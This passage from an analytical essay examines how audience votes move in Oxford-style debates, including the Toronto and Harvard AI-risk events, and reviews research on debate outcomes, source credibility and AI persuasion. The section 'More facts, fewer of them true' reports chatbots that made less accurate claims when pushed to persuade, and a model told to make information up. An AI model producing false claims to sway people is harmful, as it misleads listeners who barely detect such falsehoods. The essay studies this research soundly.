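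Drutman also found that positions that started out popular tended to lose support and unpopular ones to gain it, most strongly on science and technology and much less on economics and politics. In *Debating Economics* (2009), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok noted the same pattern in a smaller set of debates collected by his colleague Robin Hanson. He argues that this shouldn't happen if the teams are evenly matched on average. New information shouldn't push people in a predictable direction, because anyone who can predict that a debate will make them more doubtful already has a reason to be more doubtful.

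The argument is a good one about how confident each person should be, but a vote records only which side they choose. If most supporters of a popular motion are barely convinced and most of its opponents are certain, more supporters than opponents will switch sides, even if nobody could have predicted which way their own confidence would move. Tabarrok considers something like this, along with the possibility that equal fractions of both camps switch. He doubts it because opinion doesn't drift towards a 50–50 split on every question. People agree, for example, that the moon is not made of cheese. But organisers of Oxford-style debates look for motions with credible people on both sides, and a drift towards the middle is less implausible on those.

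A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias pointed out another, more mundane explanation. Suppose an audience starts at 60% for, 20% against and 20% undecided, and the debate's only effect is to split the undecided equally. The final vote is then 70% to 30%. The motion's share of decided votes has fallen from 75% to 70%, so a chart like Drutman's would show a popular position losing ground even though nobody abandoned it.

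Popular sides do sometimes win easily. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reports on a debate on free speech at Yale in which support for the motion rose from 49% to 66%, while opposition fell from 27% to 25% and the undecided from 24% to 9%. The blog calls this a rout because both sides gain in most Intelligence Squared debates.

### First votes that people don't mean

Tabarrok's best guess was that many people who say they are undecided are lying. The number of undecided people fell in every debate he looked at, often by a lot. In one debate, on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, about 30% of the audience claimed to have no view beforehand. He doubted that so many adults had no opinion on the subject and that most of them then formed one in a single evening. If people who hold the less popular view are the most likely to hide it in the first vote, that side will appear to gain support.

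Tabarrok asked his readers how to test this, and transition matrices provide a partial answer. In the "Trigger Warning" debate, slightly more of the undecided went to the popular side than to the unpopular one. The unpopular side still gained ground on it because more people switched from the popular side to the unpopular side than the reverse. Hidden opponents among the undecided therefore can't explain that result, though they may explain others.

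Some people probably cast a false first vote out of politeness, because they feel they ought to hear the speakers before taking sides. Others do so tactically, like those Harris described to Donvan. A supporter who first votes undecided adds one vote to their side's gain. A supporter who first votes for the other side helps twice as much, because the other side also loses a vote at the end. A handful of such voters can decide a close debate. Three could have decided the 2.43-point win at the Soho Forum if 200 people had voted. In Toronto, three sceptics in every hundred voters could have produced the entire official swing by voting for the motion first, though there is no sign that they did.

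Epstein believes that the vast majority of his audience vote sincerely and that insincere votes tend to cancel out, since both sides have people willing to cast them. They are less likely to cancel out when only one side has publicly encouraged them. Epstein replies that only a handful of subscribers read the winning side's Substack note and that he has no real evidence it affected the vote, but the forum's website still labels the result "open to question".

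Nobody seems to have measured how common tactical voting is, but transition matrices put an upper limit on how many people first voted for their opponents and then voted honestly. In the debate on Western democracy, only 8% of the audience switched sides in each direction, so at most 8% of the audience on either side can have done this. The limit for people who falsely claimed to be undecided is much higher, because at least 22% of the audience left that group. Organisers could learn more by asking people for their opinion when they buy a ticket and comparing the answers with the first vote in the hall.

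A sincere first vote can also mislead. Caplan was on the losing side of an Intelligence Squared debate on the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere". Writing for Econlib (2013), he suggests that many people voted for it at the start because they favoured immigration by ordinary American standards, which fall far short of open borders, and that the debate then made them take the words literally. If he is right, the organisers recorded a change of mind in people whose views on immigration had stayed the same. Caplan admits that the theory is self-serving and that his only striking evidence is that his own teammate fitted the description.

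### The Harvard figures again

The Harvard debate had no winner, so the audience had no reason to vote tactically. Their mean estimate also started near the middle of the scale, at 50.5%. Under the two-camp formula, even switching produces no net movement from a 50% start. Much the same reasoning applies to a scale of probabilities, because people in the middle have as much room to go down as up. So the drift caused by even switching, which could explain the Toronto result, can't explain the Harvard one.

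Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Kestin and Soares express how lopsided this is as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. One is that each change was as likely to be up as down. The other is that the chance of an upward change was 29 in 35, or about 83%, exactly the proportion they observed. The ratio is

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

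so the data are about 3,700 times more probable under the second hypothesis. This is the most favourable comparison possible, since Kestin and Soares took the 83% from the data. Someone who had predicted 70% in advance would get a ratio of about 800. But a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 8,600 attempts, so chance is not a serious explanation on any of these calculations.

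We can't tell from the likelihood ratio why people moved up. If 23 of the 89 respondents had raised their answer by one range to be agreeable, and the other 12 changes had split evenly, the count would still be 29 up and six down. That would be a large demand effect, but the survey can't rule it out.

Dropout is more likely to have distorted the size of the result than its direction. Forty people answered the first survey but have no matching second one. For decreases to match increases, at least 23 of them would have had to lower their estimates, even if none raised theirs. That seems very unlikely, since it is well over half of the forty, and only 7% of the people whom Kestin and Soares could match lowered theirs. If none of the forty changed their estimates, the average rise across all 129 people would be a little over four points, compared with a little over six among the matched people.

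All of these figures come from the evening of the event. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias suspected that people who vote straight after a debate are really reporting which arguments they remember best, and suggested asking them again a week or a month later. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience just after an hour with Soares, when his arguments were freshest in their memory.

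## Do better arguments win?

Whether the side that gains support in a debate argued better depends on what "better" means, and it can mean at least three things. An argument may be sound, meaning that its premises are true and support its conclusion. It may be well supported, meaning that the speaker gives plenty of reasons and evidence, whether or not they are correct. Or listeners may rate it as convincing.

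An argument can easily convince listeners without being sound or offering many reasons. In Toronto, LeCun compared the risk from AI to the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. The comparison is sound only if the two chances are similar, and it gives no reason to think they are, but a listener may still find it vivid and convincing. Researchers can count the reasons given in any debate or collect ratings of the arguments, but they can rarely check whether the arguments are sound, especially on catastrophic AI risk, where nobody knows the right answer.

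### What the winners of 118 debates talked about

*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) tried to separate the effect of what debaters talk about from that of how they put it. The researchers used transcripts of 118 Intelligence Squared U.S. debates, averaging about 17,500 words each. A program first sorted each debate's sentences by vocabulary into about 14 topics, such as the execution of innocent people in a debate on abolishing the death penalty. It then treated each unbroken run of sentences by one side on one topic as an argument.

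It then measured features of the language in each argument, such as the use of numbers, questions, pronouns, hedging words and words for particular emotions, and how much each side said in reply to its opponents on the same topic.

The unusual step was to give every topic a hidden strength, strong or weak, for each side. Nobody supplied these labels. The program counted each feature separately in strong and weak topics, so that saying "you" ten times on a strong topic could help a side while saying it ten times on a weak topic hurt. If *F* is the list of feature totals for the side supporting the motion, *A* is the same list for its opponents, and *w* is a list of weights, the two sides' scores are

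score for = max *w* · (*F* − *A*)

score against = max *w* · (*A* − *F*)

where "max" means that the program tries the possible strong and weak labels and keeps the ones that give that side its highest score. It predicts that the side with the higher score won.

To find the weights, the program started from a guess, for instance that a topic is strong for whichever side uses it more. It found weights that fitted the known winners, revised the labels to suit the weights, and repeated these steps until the weights settled. Wang and colleagues tested the program by training it on 117 debates and predicting the winner of the one left out, and they repeated this for each debate.

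| Basis for the prediction | Correct | Debates out of 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the side for the motion | 50.8% | 60 |
| Applause and laughter | 58.5% | 69 |
| Language features alone | 66.1% | 78 |
| Language features with topic strength | 73.7% | 87 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the persuasive force of the content plays a crucial role in who wins, but their predictions don't support a claim that strong. For a new debate, the program is given no information about how good the arguments are. It assigns the strong and weak labels using the same language features as the language-only version. Its improvement over that version therefore shows that winners' language varies from topic to topic in a recognisable way. That would happen if people talk differently when they have good material, but also if they talk differently on topics they have rehearsed.

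The improvement also amounts to only nine debates. Wang and colleagues tried eight versions of the program, with different starting guesses and constraints, and got accuracies from 67.8% to 73.7%. The headline figure is the highest of these, and the least accurate version got two more debates right than the language-only one.

They also found that 59.5% of the winners' topics were strong, compared with 54.5% of the losers'. This is close to circular, because for this analysis the program had learned from the results of all 118 debates how to identify a strong topic.

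The better evidence comes from three people who judged the topics in 20 of the debates, looking at the arguments from both sides, without having been shown the results. Among coherent topics, they rated 44.4% as strong for the winners and 30.1% as strong for the losers. All three found more strong topics on the winning side, though they agreed only modestly about individual topics (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

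It seems more likely that the readers found the winners' arguments stronger than that they just preferred arguments for views they already held. Drutman found that positions popular at the start tended to lose ground, so if the readers' views resembled the audience's, this bias would more often have led them to favor the losers. The readers couldn't see or hear the speakers, but they still had the speakers' wording, so the comparison doesn't fully separate content from style. A further test would be to rewrite every argument in the same flat prose before anyone rated it.

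None of this measures whether arguments are sound. In the death penalty debate, a speaker for abolition cited a 4.1% error rate in capital convictions and asked whether the audience would accept that "in flying airplanes". Much the same comparison persuaded Graham to vote for the AI motion. An opponent replied that an innocent person is more likely to die in prison under a life sentence than under a death sentence. The program labelled the first argument strong and the reply weak. The reply is a serious one if true, but the label did not depend on whether it was true.

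The official result is a rough measure of persuasion. In debates like the one on assisted suicide, the official losers had better conversion rates, so a program trained on official winners learns to imitate the less persuasive side.

### Answering the other side

Debaters can also win by how they deal with their opponents' points. *Winning on the Merits* drew on an earlier study of mostly the same debates, *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016), which tracks ideas through the words debaters use. It compares the two sides' opening statements, made before they interact, and treats the 20 words that most distinguish each side as that side's talking points. On the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the supporters' words included "debt" and "boomer", and the opponents' included "volunteer" and "economy". The opponents had said that 73% of millennials volunteered for a nonprofit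 in 2012. In the discussion, a supporter took up "volunteer", arguing that young people volunteer for their college applications.

Both sides used their own talking points less once the discussion began. The drop was slightly larger for the eventual winners, but a difference that size would arise by chance about one time in 12.

The difference was clearer for what the study calls discussion points, words that one side introduces during the discussion and the other side then uses at least twice. A debate has about ten of them. Winners took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losers did, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A program using all these measures picked the winner in 63% of 105 debates, or 65% when it selected the most useful ones. Guessing would get about half right, and a program that used only how much each side spoke did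 no better.

Counting words is a crude way to follow ideas. Three annotators checked 50 randomly chosen discussion points and rejected 13, often because the word referred to different ideas at different moments. Of the remaining 37, opponents took up 26 to challenge them and seven to support them, and four were unclear. So when winners use their opponents' words, they are mostly disputing what the opponents said.

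Advising debaters to engage more with the other side may not help them win, because responding could be a sign of having better arguments rather than a cause of winning. A team tends to take up a point when it has a good answer and change the subject when it doesn't. In that case, a team that responded more without having better answers would gain nothing.

The pattern may not hold outside live debates either. Durmus and Cardie (2019) tried the same measures on 1,635 written debates from the website debate.org in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*. The measures predicted the winner 58.7% of the time, compared with 58.5% for text length and 57.2% for always guessing the more common result. Durmus and Cardie suggest that people arguing online often don't lay out their main points in the first round, which would leave the method with little to track. Facts about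 the debaters and voters predicted the winner better than anything in the language of the debates.

If answering objections helps, the format at Harvard was unusually good for Soares, because he had no opponent to rebut his answers.

### Picking a winner and changing one's mind

The Intelligence Squared votes don't record which side each listener thought had argued better. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected such judgments for *This House Debates AI*. They arranged 100 Oxford-style debates, each of six turns, between 20 experienced human debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024. Five raters read each debate without knowing which side was human and which was the model, chose a winner, and scored 11 aspects of quality.

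The model won 256 of the 500 verdicts (51.2%), and its average score placed it sixth among the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most aspects of substance, including evidence and originality. The ratings show how good readers thought the evidence was, not whether it was correct.

Belluzzo and colleagues also asked the raters for their own view of the motion before and after the debate. Raters tended to move towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether that side was human or AI.

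Several explanations could account for the correlation between raters moving towards one side and naming it the winner. Raters may have found that side's arguments convincing, and so both agreed with it and named it the winner. They may have decided that the more fluent side had won, then adjusted their own views to fit that verdict. They may have leaned slightly towards one side from the start, read its arguments more generously, and finished both more convinced and more impressed. Some may only have wanted their answers to look consistent.

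A future study could ask half the raters for their opinion of the motion without asking them who won. If their opinions shifted as much as the other raters' did, choosing a winner could not have caused the shift. The study could also test the effect of fluency by giving some raters a polished version of an argument and others a plain one.

People don't always side with the debaters they think argued better. The commenter who thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points in Toronto still ended up closer to Bengio's view.

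### More facts, fewer of them true

Experiments on chatbot persuasion come closer to showing cause and effect because researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of argument and include a control group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue by text with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers randomly varied the strategy the model was told to use.

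Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than this basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

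Models pushed to produce more claims were less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy also fell by about two points when open-source Llama models wrote several replies at each turn and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A model told to make information up persuaded people no better, and conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account. David Rand, who worked on the research, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth.

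In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found partial support for the idea that facts help persuade voters. In Canada, talking to an AI that favoured Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when the AI was told to avoid facts and evidence. They found no reliable difference between the two versions in vote choice for his rival, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. The effects in the United States were smaller, at 2.1 points for Kamala Harris and 1.4 for Donald Trump.

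Human debaters appear to benefit from facts in the same way. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, to persuade strangers by text. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write messages as short and slow as a human's, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

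Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A stage debate differs from these typed conversations in two ways. First, typing severely limited the human debaters, who wrote about 54 words per message while the AI wrote 294. A speaker could say everything the AI wrote in a typical conversation, about 1,900 words, in 13 minutes. Second, a stage debater has an opponent who knows the subject and can point out false claims. But refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it, so if a speaker makes many doubtful claims, the opponent may leave several unanswered.

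Most of the opinion change in these experiments faded. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the American change in candidate preference lasted more than a month, or a quarter if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original view. In a direct comparison of the two groups at the follow-up, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero.

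In the 2026 study, the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (indistinguishable from zero) after five to ten months, and the effect of AI fell from 12.9 to 1.9. If the six-point rise at Harvard faded as quickly, it would have almost disappeared by the end of the year. It may have lasted longer, because people who attend an event on AI extinction are likely to keep reading and talking about it.

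### When the right answer is known

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether debate favours sound arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged the claims before and after AI debaters argued about them, and the study compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single AI adviser. Debate improved judges' accuracy more than consultancy did. Accuracy on the COVID-19 claims rose by up to 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptical judges who had started out wrong.

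In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters argued for opposite statements over three rounds and were told to treat winning as their main aim and never concede. People still corrected their judgments, though weaker AI models did not. So debate can lead people towards the truth even when the debaters' main aim is to win.

This is encouraging for debates on AI risk, but less so than it looks. Good evidence is usually easier to find for a true claim about vaccines than for a false one, which gives the debater defending the truth an advantage. Such evidence is scarce on both sides for claims about what a future superintelligence would want. The sceptical judges' smaller gains are also discouraging, because these judges had the most to learn from a debate.

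### Ten arguments about AI risk

Both sides in a debate on AI risk can choose from many arguments, but there is little research on which ones persuade audiences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes a lack of data even on which arguments experts find most plausible.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, tested arguments for AI risk directly on the public. It had published the arguments on its website as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, each with a few counterarguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports how Americans responded to them in what the group calls "a small and scrappy poll". People first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated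 the chance again. Some read a control argument, which had the same introduction but said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. In that round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in 15. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points. People who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

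In the first round, AI Impacts printed the counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. If raising and lowering were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 80 times. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. This fits the difference between Harvard, where the audience heard one advocate, and Toronto, where the audience heard both sides.

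The counterarguments may have had an unfair advantage because they came last and nobody answered them. For example, after the argument that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals, readers saw the counterargument that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. A believer in the risk would have a reply, and one commenter suggested printing such replies in future surveys. AI Impacts didn't test the counterarguments one at a time, so its results don't show which ones reassured people most.

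The arguments fell into rough groups by how much they raised estimates:

| Argument | In brief | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | People whom AI makes far more powerful may choose futures that others would find catastrophic | Highest |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and lets more people get them | Highest |
| Speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | Highest |
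| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with greater abilities will dominate humans | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | People build very capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare | Middle |
| Inferiority | AI makes better decisions, so people hand most of them over and lose control | Middle |
| Black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work, so powerful ones may do enormous unintended harm | Low |
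| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that can leave everyone worse off | Low |
| Large impacts | Very large changes tend to bring large risks | Low |
| Control | AI may contribute substantially to making music | Low |
| Expert opinion | Typical experts give a substantial chance of catastrophe, such as 5% | Lowest |

The ranking of the arguments is uncertain. Each argument had about 45 readers in the main round, of whom perhaps 16 changed their estimate. For the average argument, only about two more readers raised their estimate than lowered it. Chance alone would typically make that margin differ by four or five readers between two equally effective arguments.

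Still, the highest-ranked arguments mostly concern people misusing AI or events moving faster than people can respond, while arguments about AI systems with their own goals rank lower. Quinnipiac similarly found that more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm. If this ranking is right, advocates who focus on superintelligence with its own goals, as Soares and Tegmark do, have not chosen the easiest case to make to the public.

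Participants' ratings of how compelling they found each argument were a poor guide to whether it changed their beliefs. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. The argument about music production had the third-highest average, so ratings alone would have made it look like one of the better reasons to fear AI. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate of the risk from 26% to zero.

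The argument from expert opinion came last, even though campaigners often appeal to it. Another commenter on the AI Impacts post offered a partial explanation. People's estimates before they read anything averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and the argument they then read included 5% as an example of what experts think. AI Impacts had counted the argument as successful if estimates rose, but someone who starts at 24% and trusts the experts has good reason to lower their estimate.

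## Does it matter who is speaking?

The people in AI Impacts' poll who read the argument from expert opinion learned only what "typical experts" think, without any names, faces or job titles. A debate audience has all three, and may trust one speaker more than another before either has made a point. Psychologists call this source credibility, meaning how expert and how trustworthy listeners take a speaker to be. Listeners may consider a speaker expert but not trustworthy, as when they accept that a tobacco company's chemist knows a lot about smoke but don't believe what the chemist says about it.

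### The same article under two names

In the classic experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*) gave students in a Yale history class four short articles, each with an author or periodical named at the end. One was about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students thought it came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others thought the same text came from Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the class had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had called Pravda trustworthy.

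Across the four topics, students moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. They got about 3.3 out of 4 factual questions right either way, so the source's name affected whether they accepted what they read but not how much they learned.

The main result comes from only 61 students and depends heavily on the submarine article, which moved 36% of readers when attributed to Oppenheimer and none when attributed to Pravda. Without that topic, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources falls from 16 points to about 10. On whether television would close cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. Oppenheimer also knew far more physics than Pravda's writers, so the experiment can't separate expertise from trust. No one read the articles without a named source, so it is unclear whether trusted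 sources made them more persuasive or distrusted sources made them less so.

Hovland and Weiss also asked students whether the facts justified each author's conclusion. Students who already agreed with a trusted source said yes 72% of the time, compared with 50% for those who didn't agree. For distrusted sources, the figures were 51% and 37%. Prior agreement therefore increased approval about as much as trust in the source did, so audience members who praise a speaker's fairness may do so because they already agreed with the speaker.

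After four weeks, the difference in persuasion had disappeared. Net opinion change had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to about 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. They didn't expect this to happen when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that thinking of the issue brings the speaker to mind. People who follow AI may associate LeCun or Yudkowsky with the issue this closely, but someone who has seen them once probably doesn't.

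### When people judge the speaker instead of the argument

Later experiments gave less consistent results. Expert sources sometimes persuaded people more, sometimes made no difference, and occasionally persuaded them less. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to explain this by proposing that people can change their minds by two routes. On the central route they think through the arguments, and on the peripheral route they rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's reputation or charm, or the number of reasons given. Most people use a mixture of the two.

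How carefully people think through the arguments depends on their motivation and ability. People who don't care about the subject have little reason to make the effort, and even those who care a great deal may have to rely on the speaker's credibility if they lack the background knowledge. Petty and Cacioppo also hold that opinions formed by thinking through the arguments, which they call the central route, last longer and better resist later attempts at persuasion.

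Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the role of motivation on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recording that proposed a compulsory examination for final-year students. Some believed it might start the following year, when they would have to take it, and others that it would start in ten years. Some thought the proposal came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others from a class at a local high school. The recording gave either eight strong arguments with statistics or eight weak ones that relied on anecdotes and personal opinion.

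The source's expertise mattered more when the exam was ten years away, and the quality of the arguments mattered more when it was a year away. The ten-year result was only just statistically significant. Chaiken (1980) found something similar with likable and unlikable speakers. People with little stake in the issue were persuaded more by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one, while those with more at stake were persuaded slightly more by the five.

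The Missouri students also rated how qualified the author was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The rating rose from 5.7 to 6.8 when the text was attributed to the commission instead of the high school, but from 4.9 to 7.6 when its arguments were strong instead of weak. Credibility therefore depends partly on what the speaker says, and a debater with modest credentials can gain credibility on stage by arguing well.

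It isn't obvious where AI risk falls in this scheme. A person's own death is highly relevant to them, but a catastrophe that may be decades away can feel like something that will happen to other people. People who buy tickets to a debate are presumably motivated. They are more likely to lack ability, since few of them can check a claim about how a neural network acquires goals.

### Two Turing Award winners who disagree

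Suppose a listener can't judge the technical arguments and relies on credentials. She starts out believing there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a leading AI researcher is twice as likely to warn of catastrophe if the danger is real as if it isn't, so she doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%, after hearing Bengio's warning. If she gives LeCun's reassurance equal weight, she halves the odds and returns to 10%.

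But the debate can move her if she had already heard one side. In the months before the Toronto debate, warnings from famous researchers were in the news. A listener who had taken those into account would come to the debate at 18% and have no reason to count Bengio's reputation again. She would not yet have counted LeCun's, and doing so would bring her down to 10%. She would move towards the sceptics even if neither side argued better. At Harvard, Soares was the only advocate, so no rival expert offset whatever weight people gave to his standing.

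When opposing experts have equally strong credentials, listeners who rely on credentials have to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether they seem honest, how they behave, and what they stand to gain. People tend to trust speakers who argue against their own interests. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and others in which a criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement.

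Both sides of the AI risk debate can point to speakers' interests. Bengio was warning about a field he had helped to create, which looks like testimony against his own interest. LeCun worked for a company that was building AI, and von Wendt wondered whether his optimism was sincere or due to his job. A sceptic could answer that dire warnings also bring attention and donations, and that Soares runs an organisation devoted to the problem and was at Harvard to discuss his book. None of these interests shows that anyone is wrong, but a listener who can't follow the dispute about neural networks can easily follow one about speakers' financial interests.

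### Looks, pronouns and gloomy words

Paxton and Dale (2014), in *Leveraging Linguistic Content and Debater Traits to Predict Debate Outcomes*, tested whether debaters' attractiveness and word choice were related to who won and how the vote changed in 48 Intelligence Squared debates with 229 debaters. About 95 students rated each debater's attractiveness from a small photograph. A program counted negative emotional words such as "hate" and "worried", personal pronouns, and hedges such as "maybe" and "could".

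The researchers expected hedging to help, because a speaker who admits uncertainty may seem expert and modest, but they found no effect. If that is right, hedging would not hurt scientists on either side of the AI debate.

Their other results are harder to believe. Attractive debaters did better when they argued for the motion and worse when they argued against it. When either team used more negative language, the side against the motion was more likely to win. Heavy use of pronouns was associated with winning in the analysis of winners, but with losing in the analysis of vote changes.

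Paxton and Dale suggest that the labels "for" and "against" change how audiences see a debater, so that good looks clash with the negative role of an opponent. Chance is at least as good an explanation. Paxton and Dale analysed more than 6,000 turns of speech as if each were a separate observation, though there were only 48 results to explain. This is like measuring 48 people's heights 125 times each and reporting a sample of 6,000. It makes the estimates look much more precise than they are, and a few debates with unusually good-looking speakers could produce the pattern.

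Counting words also fails to separate a speaker's manner from the subject. Anyone defending the motion that AI is an existential threat has to talk about death and danger. A gloomy speaker and a cheerful one with the same script would get the same score.

Only an experiment can hold the words constant while changing what the audience perceives. The best-known case is the first televised debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon, in 1960. In *The Power of Television Images* (2003), the political scientist James Druckman randomly assigned people to watch the debate or only hear it. Random assignment avoided a problem with the familiar story that Kennedy won among television viewers and Nixon among radio listeners. Even if that story is true, the two original audiences may have differed to begin with.

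People who watched the debate were more likely than those who only listened to think Kennedy had won. They also relied more on their impressions of personality to evaluate the candidates. But they learned more from the debate too, so the pictures didn't simply distract them from the substance.

Some of this should carry over to a debate on AI, where the audience can see who looks nervous or irritated, but the effect may be smaller. Voters choosing a president have good reason to care about character because they are choosing the person. People voting on whether AI could cause extinction have less reason to, except where character helps them judge a speaker's honesty.

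### Scientists and journalists on AI

Researchers can also keep a message about AI the same and change only the name attached to it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans. Participants read that AI was good for the environment, because it saves energy, or bad for it, because it uses so much. The text came from either a scientist or a news outlet, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5, and the other groups differed from it as follows:

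| Message | Scientist | News outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the messenger made a difference of at most two points, compared with about 50 for changing the message. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes and detected an effect of the messenger on only one, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. With more than a dozen independent outcomes, chance alone would produce at least one such result about half the time. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness did equally well.

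The speaker may still matter in a debate about extinction. The journalists in this experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so scientists' authority backed the message in both cases. A label on a short text also makes the speaker much less noticeable than standing on a stage does. And nobody argued back, so readers never had to decide which of two sources to believe, which is when credibility should matter most.

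The negative message, about AI's energy use, affected more than people's views on the environment. It also made them 10.5 points more pessimistic, on the same scale, about AI's effect on humanity, which the text did not discuss. A speaker may be able to make an audience more worried about AI in general without mentioning extinction.

AI Impacts' poll was about extinction, but its expert-opinion argument changed both the argument and the authority behind it. A proper test would give everyone the same case for or against extinction risk and attribute it at random to a university scientist, the head of an AI company, a journalist or a politician. The company head would be the most interesting speaker, because some people would take a warning from someone who sells AI as an admission against interest, and others as advertising for a very powerful product. The average effect could be close to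 zero even if the speaker mattered a great deal to both groups.

### Did Mitchell make LeCun look moderate?

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt attributes the small swing to the sceptics in Toronto to how the speakers were paired. Bengio and Tegmark held almost the same views, while LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about a lot. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous if people built it badly, but said nobody would be stupid enough to do so. Mitchell didn't expect it in the foreseeable future and called the worry ungrounded speculation.

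Von Wendt thinks the disagreement between LeCun and Mitchell helped the sceptics, even though they could not both be right about what was coming. LeCun seemed to stand between Mitchell and the two worried speakers, where an undecided listener would feel comfortable. Mitchell's dismissiveness may also have made it easier to believe that two distinguished scientists were deluded, while LeCun, who attacked nobody, kept his reputation for good manners. Von Wendt suggests that the worried side should do the same, for example by pairing Bengio with Yudkowsky so that Bengio would look like the moderate.

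Von Wendt calls the explanation "highly speculative", and his bias is relevant because he was sure beforehand that Bengio and Tegmark had much better arguments, so he needed another explanation when they lost ground. Not all commenters on his post shared this premise. One preferred LeCun and Mitchell's arguments and regretted that the organisers had invited Tegmark, who in this reader's view relied on appeals to authority. Another agreed with von Wendt about the arguments but thought Mitchell came across as confident, which most audiences like, and that her opponents had missed obvious chances to reply.

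Other commenters offered explanations that don't require either side to have performed better. One guessed that when people with no strong opinion hear two teams that sound equally clever, they decide the matter is complicated and move towards 50–50. Another had noticed that newspapers explained the case for worry in detail but often reduced the case against it to a complaint about distraction from present harms. For readers of those newspapers, the sceptics' arguments would have been the new ones, so they could have shifted beliefs in the same way as LeCun's credentials.

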